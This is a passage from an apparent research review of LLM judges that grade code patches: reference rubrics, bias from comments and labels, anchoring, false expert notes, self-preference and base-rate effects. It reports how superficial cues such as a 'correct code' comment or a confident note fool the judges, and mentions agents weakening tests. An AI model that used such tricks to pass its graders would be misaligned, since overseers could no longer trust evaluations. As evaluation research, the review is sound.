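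The comparison is biased towards the revised rubrics because the human raters used the same rubrics to decide which patches were valid. If a rubric still contained an unnecessary requirement, a judge that followed it would agree with the raters, while a judge that saw only the reference might be marked wrong for accepting a working patch. The kappa of 0.75 therefore shows that the model applies a rubric much as people do, but not that it can recognise correct patches.

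Some unnecessary requirements seem to have survived the editing. The paper's sample rubric for an uninitialized C++ variable requires the fix to set the value in the class definition, although setting it in the constructor would normally work as well. Using the revised rubrics, the judge rejected 219 of the 504 patches that had passed their reproduction tests. About 61% of the reasons it gave concerned rubric requirements such as coding style or memory management, and the paper acknowledges that a patch rejected for these reasons may still fix the bug.

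In five cases the judge cited compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed. The rubric required an extra dependency because the reference fix used a header file that these patches did not use.

Nearly all the bugs were in C++, one repair agent wrote every patch, and the judge was a 2025 model. A newer judge might make better use of the raw reference patch.

### Rubrics written without the accepted fix

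A model can also write a rubric without seeing any fix, as Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI showed. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the repository and wrote criteria for each issue, each with a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3. The criteria covered where the patch should make changes, whether it meets the issue's requirements, whether it avoids cheating (by weakening tests, for instance), and whether the code should run as intended. GPT-5 then gave each criterion a mark *s* of 1 if the patch met it and 0 if it didn't. The patch's score was Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, the weighted share of criteria it met.

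The researchers used these scores to pick the best of 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. They compared this with the method described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a stand-in reference and GPT-5 rates each candidate's similarity to it. The figures are the percentage of issues on which the chosen patch passed the tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
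|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Issue and patch only | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Similarity to the agent's reference | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |

Judging patches by rubric beat judging them by similarity to a reference by 5.6 points on the first set of patches and 4.6 on the second. (The paper's text gives 4.6 for both, but that doesn't match its table for the first set.) GPT-5 also did slightly better with no reference than with the one the agent had written. According to the paper, this is because comparing patches with a reference penalises correct fixes written in a different style.

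Some of the agent's references may have been wrong, and the paper does not report how many passed the tests. The agent also needed more time to write a reference than a rubric. According to an appendix, references written within 30 turns were too poor to use, so the researchers allowed 50. The appendix gives a score of 36.6% for the first set instead of 35.0%. The result is a good reason not to replace a missing reference with an agent's own attempt, but it can't show that rubrics would beat the maintainers' fix.

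In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judges answered each question themselves and then used their answer as the reference. This made them better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right. When it was wrong, they became less accurate because they could penalise correct answers.

Rubrics written without seeing the fix can also include unnecessary requirements. The maintainers' own patches all pass the tests, but they scored 0.82 out of 1 on average when the researchers graded them with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. They lost points most consistently on criteria about where to make changes, because the rubrics prescribed locations the maintainers hadn't used. The researchers also had GPT-5 review the criteria failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5, which could see the tests and the reference, classed 54% of these criteria as useful objections and 46%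 as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful.

Some of the rubrics' advantage came from reading the repository. When the model wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, results dropped by 4.0 points on the first set and 1.4 on the second. On the first set, the drop removed the whole advantage over a judge with no rubric.

### Evidence from other kinds of judging

How much a correct reference helps seems to depend on how many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a judge could see while it looked for errors in texts written by models. For questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. For news summaries, the judge raised fewer false complaints when it could read the original article, but also showing it a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain in precision. A patch falls somewhere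 between these cases, because people can write a fix in many ways, but the issue and the rest of the code often determine most of what it has to do.

A judge can also reject an answer only because its wording differs from the reference, but it is hard to tell how often this happens. *Veritas* examined the judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which compares an agent's answer with a list of reference claims. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the claims on 47 of 500 tasks. But it also failed to accept exact copies of the claims on 25 tasks, and it changed its verdict on 72 when it scored identical text twice. Many of the 47 rejections could therefore be random variation.

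Nobody seems to have tested a patch judge with a deliberately faulty reference patch. The nearest full experiment is about marking physics answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. The models marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution provided, with the correct solution, and with a false solution containing an error such as a flipped sign or a result ten times too large. The average gap between the models' mean mark for an answer and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available, was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with the false one.

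The correct solution helped only with flawed answers. On the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, the average error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. The overall averages imply that the error on the remaining answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. This fits the results for Claude 3 Opus, where the reference reduced false acceptances but not false rejections.

With the false solution, the models gave many correct answers almost no marks, partly because the prompt told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution provided. The prompt also told them to give credit for a different method if it was clearly correct, but they still marked down answers whose results disagreed with the false solution.

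*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found a similar effect when judges checked the values that an agent passes to a software tool. A reference derived from the agent's full history improved every judge on every benchmark. The researchers then replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, without changing the rest of the text. On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

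Judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions, and the judges often relied on their prior knowledge instead. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews results of both kinds and concludes that how far a model follows a signal such as a reference answer depends on the task and the form of the signal.

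The judge's memory of the project probably matters for patches too. It may help a model notice a mistake in a reference fix for Django, but with a company's private code, the reference may be the model's only evidence of the intended behaviour. If that reference is wrong, the judge is likely to accept a candidate that repeats the mistake and reject one that avoids it.

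## What mistakes do these judges make?

A judge can reach a wrong verdict even when the reference patch is sound and the judge doesn't apply it too strictly. It may misread what the code does, or it may be influenced by something that doesn't affect the code's behaviour, such as a comment, a label or an earlier reviewer's opinion. The second kind of mistake is often easier to prevent, because a program can delete a comment or an old score before the judge reads the patch.

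### Misread code

Claude Opus 4.5 made 19 mistakes on the 170 curated pairs when using Ugare and Chandra's template. It could read the repository and the tests, and it compared two agents' patches with each other instead of with a reference. Ugare and Chandra attribute roughly half of the mistakes to missed differences, where the judge called two patches equivalent although only one passed the tests.

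The published accuracy figures fit a set of 70 non-equivalent and 100 equivalent pairs, which gives these counts:

| Mistake | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Called non-equivalent patches equivalent (of 70) | 15 | 12 |
| Called equivalent patches non-equivalent (of 100) | 22 | 7 |

The template mostly removed false alarms. It prevented few missed differences, which would have been false acceptances if one patch in each pair had been the reference.

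Ugare and Chandra also examined the judge's remaining errors on the 200 randomly chosen patches, where it did see the reference. They name three main causes but don't say how common each was. The examples below are invented.

One cause was incomplete tracing, where the judge assumed what a function did without following the call. Suppose a candidate fix for `parse_duration` starts by calling a helper that already exists in the library:

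```python
text = clean(text)
```

A judge might guess that the helper `clean` deletes every space. If the helper's only line is `return text.strip()`, it deletes just the spaces at either end, and `"1h 30m"` still causes a crash.

The judge also guessed what outside libraries did. Nobody had installed the project's dependencies, so it often had only a function's name to go on. Suppose the candidate has to clean a whole column of durations in a pandas table:

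```python
column = column.replace(" ", "")
```

On a Python string, `replace` would delete every space. On a pandas column, the method of the same name changes only cells that consist of a single space, so `"1h 30m"` stays as it was. A judge given the source code of the exact library versions could check this without a working environment, but Ugare and Chandra did not test this.

In other cases the judge noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it. Suppose the reference and the candidate contain these lines:

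```python
text = "".join(text.split())     # reference
text = text.replace(" ", "")     # candidate
```

The reference deletes tabs as well as spaces. A judge might notice this but wrongly decide that no test uses a tab and accept the candidate, although one test contains `"1h\t30m"`, where `\t` stands for a tab. In django-13195, a real case, one patch left out a change to the code that manages users' sessions, and the judge recognized that session tests would fail as a result only when it used the template.

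FEAGENT's fixed rules are one way to address this, because the model can't dismiss a mismatch that it has predicted. The rules also cause more false alarms, as in the cases where FEAGENT reported a difference that other code in the project compensated for.

Judges can also overlook requirements that are written down for them. Shi and colleagues sorted the 25 mistakes that their judge made on patches from Google when it had a rubric but no reference. In 10, it overlooked a requirement in the rubric or failed to apply it. In another 9, it disagreed with the human raters about changes that went beyond the bug, which is partly a matter of opinion. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges also accept a larger share of failed patches when the agent is more capable, as the next section explains.

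### How a careful argument goes wrong

A judge has many chances to make an error in a long trace. If a verdict depends on 20 steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 67% of the time.

Missing steps are harder to spot than wrong ones. The template has a line for each test the judge traces, but no line for a branch it missed. In the question about the missing folder, none of the judge's five traces covered the code it overlooked, so someone reading them would not notice the gap. The judge writes its conclusion from the same text, so it has no sign of the gap either and confidently gives the wrong answer.

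One remedy is to make the judge argue against its own verdict first. AGINT requires this before the judge accepts a patch, but He and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

### Comments, names and labels

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how far a judge's verdict depends on things that don't affect how a program runs. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginners' contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They deleted all comments and asked six models whether each program was correct. Then they made one superficial change at a time and asked again. The judges saw the task description but no reference solution. These are the results for Python:

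| Change to the program | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | GPT-4o: correct rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 15% | 19% | 36% |
| Comment calling the code correct | 49% | 8% | 35% | 17% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39% | 15% | 19% | 37% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 29% | 20% | 13% | 47% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 18% | 40% | 15% | 51% |
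| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 45% | 13% | 31% | 27% |
| One unused function added | 33% | 22% | 20% | 39% |

Adding the comment "correct code" to the top of a program raised false acceptances by 12 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Claude. It also reduced false rejections, so Claude's accuracy on this balanced set rose from 72% to 74%. The comment mostly made the judges more lenient, which accuracy alone would not show.

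Claims of expertise made little difference to these two models, but comments about the wrong task made their judgments much worse. Larger amounts of padding also caused errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs in their original form and 53% after the researchers added eight unused functions.

These are short, complete programs, and the models are now old. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference would make the effects weaker or stronger. A reference plausibly helps, since it gives the judge something more reliable than comments, but misleading comments in a patch could still fool a judge that doesn't read closely. A later section covers the possibility that an agent learns to write such comments.

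Stripping comments before judging would have completely undone four of the six changes in this experiment, because the original programs had no comments. It would not have removed the random names or the unused functions. In a real project, it can also remove a comment that explains why an odd-looking line is right, and experiments on contest programs don't measure that loss. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging. The comment "correct code" then raised false acceptances by 7 points instead of 12, but the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67%.

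Labels outside the code also affect judges' decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used 2,409 pairs of attempted repairs to contest programs. In each pair, one repair passed the tests and the other failed, and the judge had to pick the right one without a reference. In one condition, the prompt described whichever repair came first as a refined revision.

The label raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 67% to 88% when the first repair was right, but lowered it from 49% to 20% when the first repair was wrong. The accuracy of the slightly larger Qwen3-4B rose from 74% to 84% in the first case and fell from 80% to 68% in the second. A GPT model improved from 83% to 93% when the label was on the right repair, which suggests that the label influenced its judgments too, but the researchers didn't test it with the label on the wrong repair.

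Even without any label, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured whichever repair came first. Swapping the order and accepting only a consistent answer guards against that. A judge that scores one candidate against a reference doesn't choose between candidates, but its prompt may still name the agent or describe the patch as a revision. *Blinding*, which means leaving such details out, removes no reliable evidence of whether the patch works.

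### Earlier scores and suggested verdicts

When an agent revises and resubmits a rejected patch, the judge may give it a score similar to the old one if that score is still in the prompt. This effect is known as *anchoring*. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the researchers included a note with the attempt number and an earlier score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark.

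Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. But the drop averaged only 0.05 points on the five code reviews, and the true effect there could be zero. The judges had no reference and were scoring written reviews, so this is weak evidence about patches.

Telling the judge to ignore an old score helped on one task but not on another. When GPT-4.1 scored one summary, a note containing an old score lowered its score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard the note and 0.63 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis. When GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into categories, wrong earlier labels lowered its accuracy by about 8 points, and the same warning removed the loss. Deleting old scores from the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on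 the task.

A suggested verdict has a much larger effect, and here there is evidence from patches. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges an agent's full working record and tools to inspect files and run code. The described inputs don't include a reference patch. After three runs without any hint, the researchers added a sentence stating that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times. They took the majority verdict each time. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a false note overturned this many correct verdicts:

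| Judge | Correct without the note (of 500) | Overturned by a false note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 393 | 10 (3%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 392 | 47 (12%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 357 | 129 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 395 | 146 (37%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, but the note misled it more often than it misled the other judges. Taking the majority of three runs did not prevent this. On these patches, a false claim of success overturned 36% of correct rejections, while a false claim of failure overturned 21% of correct acceptances. On the four other sets of tasks, false claims of failure had the larger effect.

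Across all five sets, Brown and colleagues had other models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then given in to the expert. In one database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 records had been copied correctly but still failed the agent. The two open models more often invented evidence or stopped searching too soon.

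Telling the judge to investigate more thoroughly is therefore unlikely to help. Both Claude models were slightly more likely to give in after longer investigations, though these may have been the harder cases.

When a note stated as fact that a run contained certain types of error, Sonnet 4.6 reported 46% to 65% of the types it had not reported before, compared with 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. If a reviewer's concern has to be passed on, it is therefore better to phrase it as a question.

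Brown and colleagues also added one line telling the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this line, Sonnet 4.6 gave up 5% of its correct verdicts across the five sets, down from 18% without it. However, true notes also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The researchers knew what kind of note to guard against, so the line may work less well elsewhere. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement reduced the 18% only to 16%.

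All four judges could run code. A judge that can only read has less evidence to check a confident claim against, so there is no reason to expect it to resist such claims better. These claims can also come from the agent, whose closing message often says the problem is fixed. A judge that receives only the patch has an advantage over judges that read the agent's full record, because it never sees that message.

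### Favouring its own code

A judge may be too generous to code that its own model wrote. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures this on Java and Python functions with a *bias coefficient*, which is the average difference between the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the test result (1 for pass, 0 for fail). The coefficient is positive when the judge wrongly accepts more functions than it wrongly rejects, and negative when it wrongly rejects more.

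In the earlier example of 200 patches, with 24 false acceptances and 8 false rejections, the coefficient is (24 − 8) / 200 = 0.08. This shows that the judge is lenient, but not that it favours its own model's code. To show favouritism, its coefficient would have to exceed other judges' coefficients by more on its own model's code than on other models' code. Because the two kinds of error cancel, a judge with a coefficient of zero can still make many errors of both kinds.

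There is little evidence from code on whether judges favor their own model's output. When Zhao and colleagues told judges that the first of two repairs came from the judge's own model family, accuracy changed by less than one point for GPT and Qwen3-4B and by at most three for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, much less than with the "refined" label. But a judge unaffected by such a claim might still prefer code written in its own style.

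Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 judge SWE-bench Verified patches that it had written itself, and they suggest that self-preference may be why a false note affected its judgments of them so little. Without the note, Sonnet was about as accurate as Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because most of the patches passed and a lenient judge would have scored well on them anyway.

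Removing the agent's name doesn't hide its style, so it is safer to use a judge from a different model family. Neither experiment gave the judge a reference fix, and having one should make its verdicts depend less on taste.

### Different answers to the same question

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 general prompts, ten times per prompt. The judge changed its verdict in 6.4% of repeats, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. All the changes came from ten of the 50 prompts, presumably those where the better answer was hardest to pick.

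*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a higher average of 13.6% over 29 tasks. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the result of 50 votes. By that standard, the nine votes that Huang and colleagues used for kernel patches seem reasonable. However, neither this study nor the earlier one was about patches, and a reference fix could make the verdicts more consistent.

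Voting makes a judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If a judge gives the right verdict on a patch 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes is right 90% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 10% of the time.

### Faults in what the judge receives

Sometimes the judge never receives what it is supposed to assess. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in a system for checking single steps in an agent's work. The program that turned each recorded run into text for the judge copied only the agent's messages and left out its commands, so 53 of the 60 steps under judgment were blank. An automatic check missed this because it tested only whether the text had changed since the program wrote it.

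The researchers gave the faulty text to five models without a reference and allowed them to answer that they could not decide. Of the blank steps, 26 were errors and 27 were correct. Claude Opus 5 answered that it could not decide on all 26 errors both times it was asked. The other four models each marked between 7 and 20 of the errors as wrong, and they marked correct steps as wrong about as often, between 7 and 22 of the 27.

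The fault could also have led to the false finding that later context helps a great deal. With the faulty text, Opus 5 found 2 of 30 errors when the text ended at the step in question and 17 when it could also read what happened next. After Xia and colleagues restored the missing commands, it found 20 without the later context and 22 with it.

Their experiment did not involve patches, but similar faults could affect them. A length limit could cut off the end of a long patch. The standard command `git diff` leaves out new files unless someone has first registered them with Git. If an agent puts its fix in a new file, the judge would then see a call to code that doesn't seem to exist and could reasonably reject a working patch.

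Xia and colleagues recommend testing the program that prepares the judge's input instead of relying on the judge to detect faults in it. Their tests check that required content survives the conversion, that each check detects the fault it is meant for, that a failed check stops the process, and that the judge receives exactly the text that passed. With three added controls, the system stopped 18 of 19 deliberate faults before any input reached the judge, and the remaining fault had no effect. For patches, a program could apply the text shown to the judge to a clean copy of the repository and compare the resulting files with the agent's, which requires no tests or working environment.

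### Declining to answer

A prompt that allows only a 1 or a 0 leaves no way to mark evidence as missing or useless. Opus 5's answers to the blank steps show that a third option can help, but the other models' answers show that a judge may not use it. FEAGENT uses fixed rules to decide when to choose it. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) tried something similar with a system of several agents.

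Other researchers built the MARCH system to check answers against documents. One agent gives an opinion of a program, a second splits the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Aly and colleagues used it to compare pairs of solutions to contest problems, one correct and one with a subtle bug. The solution with more confirmed claims won. The judges were small Qwen3 models working without a reference solution.

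MARCH ran without reporting any errors, but it declared a tie on 78% to 95% of pairs. In 76.6% of comparisons, it asked the same questions about both solutions, so the answers couldn't distinguish them. The checking agent also agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received.

Aly and colleagues then withheld a verdict whenever the questions were identical. A program can detect this before any checking starts, without knowing the right answer. The system still answered about half of the comparisons, and its accuracy on those was 36.9%, up from 20.7% on the full set. The same model was 73.4% accurate on the full set when asked directly, without the extra agents.

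The finding is relevant to Dockerless, which also investigates its questions without seeing the candidate. Its answers can be the same for a correct patch and a wrong one, so the verdict depends on how well the model compares the candidate with them at the end. Aly and colleagues' rule wouldn't help there, because it would withhold every verdict. A judge of single patches needs a different sign that it lacks evidence, such as a call it couldn't trace or a library whose source it couldn't read. In a project without tests, a person usually has to review the patches left without a verdict.

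## Does a judge's measured accuracy hold for new agents?

Suppose a judge accepts 93% of correct patches and 7% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is then 93% on any mix of patches, the same as the best figure for Ugare and Chandra's judge. But as in the earlier example of 200 patches, the reliability of an acceptance still depends on the *base rate*, the share of all the patches that are correct. With 10,000 patches, the judge would produce these results:

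| Correct patches | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (60%) | 5,580 | 280 | 95% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,860 | 560 | 77% |
| 500 (5%) | 465 | 665 | 41% |

For a base rate π, the last column is 0.93π / (0.93π + 0.07(1 − π)). At a base rate of 5%, the judge accepts 465 correct patches and 665 wrong ones out of 10,000, so most of the accepted patches are wrong. With a very strong agent, the rejections become unreliable instead. If 90% of the 10,000 patches are correct, the judge rejects 630 correct patches and 930 wrong ones, so 40% of its rejections are mistakes.

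Researchers often test judges on balanced sets, in which half the patches are correct. Accuracy on such a set doesn't show how the judge would do when a different share of patches is correct. For example, a judge that accepts every correct patch and 14% of wrong ones has 93% accuracy on a balanced set, but if only 5% of patches are correct, just 27% of the patches it accepts are correct. A judge that accepts 86% of correct patches and no wrong ones also has 93% accuracy on a balanced set, but all the patches it accepts are correct, whatever the share of correct patches.

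Curated sets can also change the error rates. For example, He and colleagues chose patches so that guessing which issues were easy would do little to help a judge, but in ordinary use that guess would often be right.

If a paper gives both error rates, a reader can recalculate the table for any base rate. The result is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on the new agent's patches.

### Better agents' failures are harder to reject

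*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tests this assumption with the three reference-free judges described earlier, so its findings don't directly apply to judges that see the reference patch. All 35 agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model use a command line, but most ran different models. According to the tests, the agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the 250 issues.

| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, median agent | Wrong patches accepted, lowest and highest agent | Correct patches rejected, median agent | Correlation of false acceptance with ability |
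|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

At the median error rates, approval by one of these judges is fairly weak evidence that a patch is correct. If an agent solves 65% of issues, 71% to 78% of its accepted patches would be correct, depending on the judge.

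The last column shows the correlation between the agents' ranking by false acceptance and their ranking by issues solved. Because agents fail on different issues, the false-acceptance ranking is based on comparing each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The correlation averaged 0.82 over the three judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings. By the same comparison, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

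The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than the increase for wrong patches. The judges therefore became worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones as the agents improved.

Judges also accepted failed patches less often when more of the other agents had solved the issue. The estimated acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all the other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved. This was the opposite of the study's prediction, which was based on the theory that a failure on a solvable issue is often a near miss. Strong agents fail mostly on issues that few others solve, so this effect probably raises their overall false-acceptance rates further.

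A follow-up used eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, with the same judges and prompt. The average correlation between false acceptance and ability was even higher, at 0.94, and stayed above 0.9 with any one configuration removed. The pattern is therefore not limited to mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other projects.

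### What might explain the pattern

The correlation doesn't prove that greater ability causes more false acceptances. The agents also differ in their underlying model, release date and reasoning effort, any of which could affect how a patch looks to a judge. For example, newer models might write tidier code whether or not it works. Nobody has varied such features one at a time in failed patches.

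One plausible explanation is that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without a reference answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' answers more often contained surface errors, such as contradictions. In the cases they examined, strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A patch can fail in a similar way if it fixes the reported example but misses a second function with the same fault.

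Flawed tests could also explain the pattern. If they fail correct patches from strong agents more often, some of the judges' apparent mistakes are correct verdicts. GPT-5.5's second look, described earlier, at failed patches that most of the judges had accepted partly checks this. If flawed tests were the explanation, GPT-5.5 should have disagreed with the tests more often for stronger agents. There was almost no correlation (−0.003) between an agent's ability and the share of its sampled patches on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests.

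The study also used GPT-5.5's verdicts to adjust each agent's error rates. The judges' average false-acceptance rates fell by only 2 to 4 points, and their correlation with ability hardly changed. This makes flawed tests an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because the group of 175 contained only five patches per agent and GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the other judges. Two human reviewers were due to audit the full sample but had not yet labelled any patches.

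Agents' final messages don't seem to be the cause either. The judges in the main experiment never saw these messages, and a separate randomized experiment tested their effect. It used patches by 21 agents for 100 issues and showed each judge the patch alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, all within the range of chance. A larger effect remains possible for judges that read an agent's full working record.

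### Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers may use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the current one. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee that its mistakes cancel out. If the new version is stronger and its failures are harder to reject, the judge will exaggerate the improvement.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared three judges with tests on 20 pairs of successive agent versions, chosen before the judges gave their verdicts. The tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and no clear difference in the other eleven. The judges' conclusions differed from the test results in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge found an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in three it missed a clear one. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was moved to higher reasoning effort and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent,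 the share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but GPT-5 mini estimated a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol 9.6.

The judges disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons. A simulated judge with similar overall accuracy, but no tendency to favour particular agents, would have disagreed in about a third of them. Such a judge makes real differences look smaller, so it often misses them. The actual judges instead overstated the new version's gain by an average of 2.8 points. In half of the pairs, the real difference was less than 5 points.

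A judge can rank a wide range of agents well and still be unreliable for close comparisons. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 customer-service agents using judges that read whole conversations, including tool use. The ranking by the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, compared with less than 1% of the time when they were far apart.

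Averaging four judges didn't reduce the 31% error rate, because the judges tended to get the same pairs of agents wrong. Withholding a verdict when the gap between two agents' scores was small enough to be noise reduced the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

A judge can also favour the wrong agent because its standard differs from the developer's. In another experiment in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, GPT-6 Sol assessed two agents' conversations with shop customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's task completion rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but the judge put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. Claude often wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same turn, which the shop's written policy forbade but the official scoring ignored. When the judge rejected Claude's successful conversations, it cited this rule nearly a third of the time. A patch judge could make the same kind of mistake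 if one version of an agent often tidied up unrelated code.

### Why old error rates make a poor correction

If someone has measured a judge's error rates, simple algebra can correct its overall score for an agent. Let *p* be the true share of correct patches, *t* the share of correct patches that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The judge then accepts a share *q* of all the patches:

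*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + *Jp*, where *J* = *t* − *f*

*J* is *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong patches equally often. Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from medical screening and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / *J*

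Estimating *t* and *f* requires patches with known labels. A developer may already have such patches from the old version of an agent and want to reuse the error rates measured on them for the new version. This works if the rates are the same for both versions.

Suppose they are not. Let *D* be the new version's true gain and *J* the index measured on the old version. Let δ be the *differential error*, the extra share of the new version's patches that the judge accepts because its error rates have changed. If *t* and *f* change by Δ*t* and Δ*f*, and the new version's true success rate is *p*ₙ, then δ = Δ*t* · *p*ₙ + Δ*f* · (1 − *p*ₙ). The uncorrected and corrected results are:

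- The judged gain is *JD* + δ, so its error is δ − (1 − *J*)*D*.
- The corrected gain is (*JD* + δ) / *J* = *D* + δ/*J*, so its error is δ/*J*.

The correction restores the real gain to its full size, but it also enlarges the differential error. Suppose the judge accepted 80% of the old version's correct patches and 40% of its wrong ones, so *J* = 0.4. The old version solves 60% of issues and the new one 62%, a true gain of 2 points. The judge accepts about 48% of the new version's wrong patches. Since 38% of its patches are wrong, δ is about 3 points.

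The judge accepts 64.0% of the old version's patches and 67.8% of the new version's, a gain of 3.8 points. The corrected success rate for the new version is (67.8 − 40) / 0.4 = 69.5%, which gives a corrected gain of 9.5 points. The true gain is 2.0 points.

The correction can help when the real gain is large and the error rates have barely changed. For example, with the same *J*, a true gain of 20 points, and a differential error of 1 point, the raw result is 11 points too low and the corrected result is 2.5 points too high. But the correction does the most harm when the true gain is small, as it often is between successive versions of an agent.

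In the 60 comparisons from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the result worse in 59 of them. The judges' median values of *J* were 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any differential error by roughly three to five. It also multiplied random error, but that explains only part of the increase. For simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the corrected error was about 1.5 to 1.7 times the raw error, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges.

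A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did better. Its average error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points, but it judged only 87% of the patches before a service outage.

The same correction can also widen the error when a judge ranks two models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

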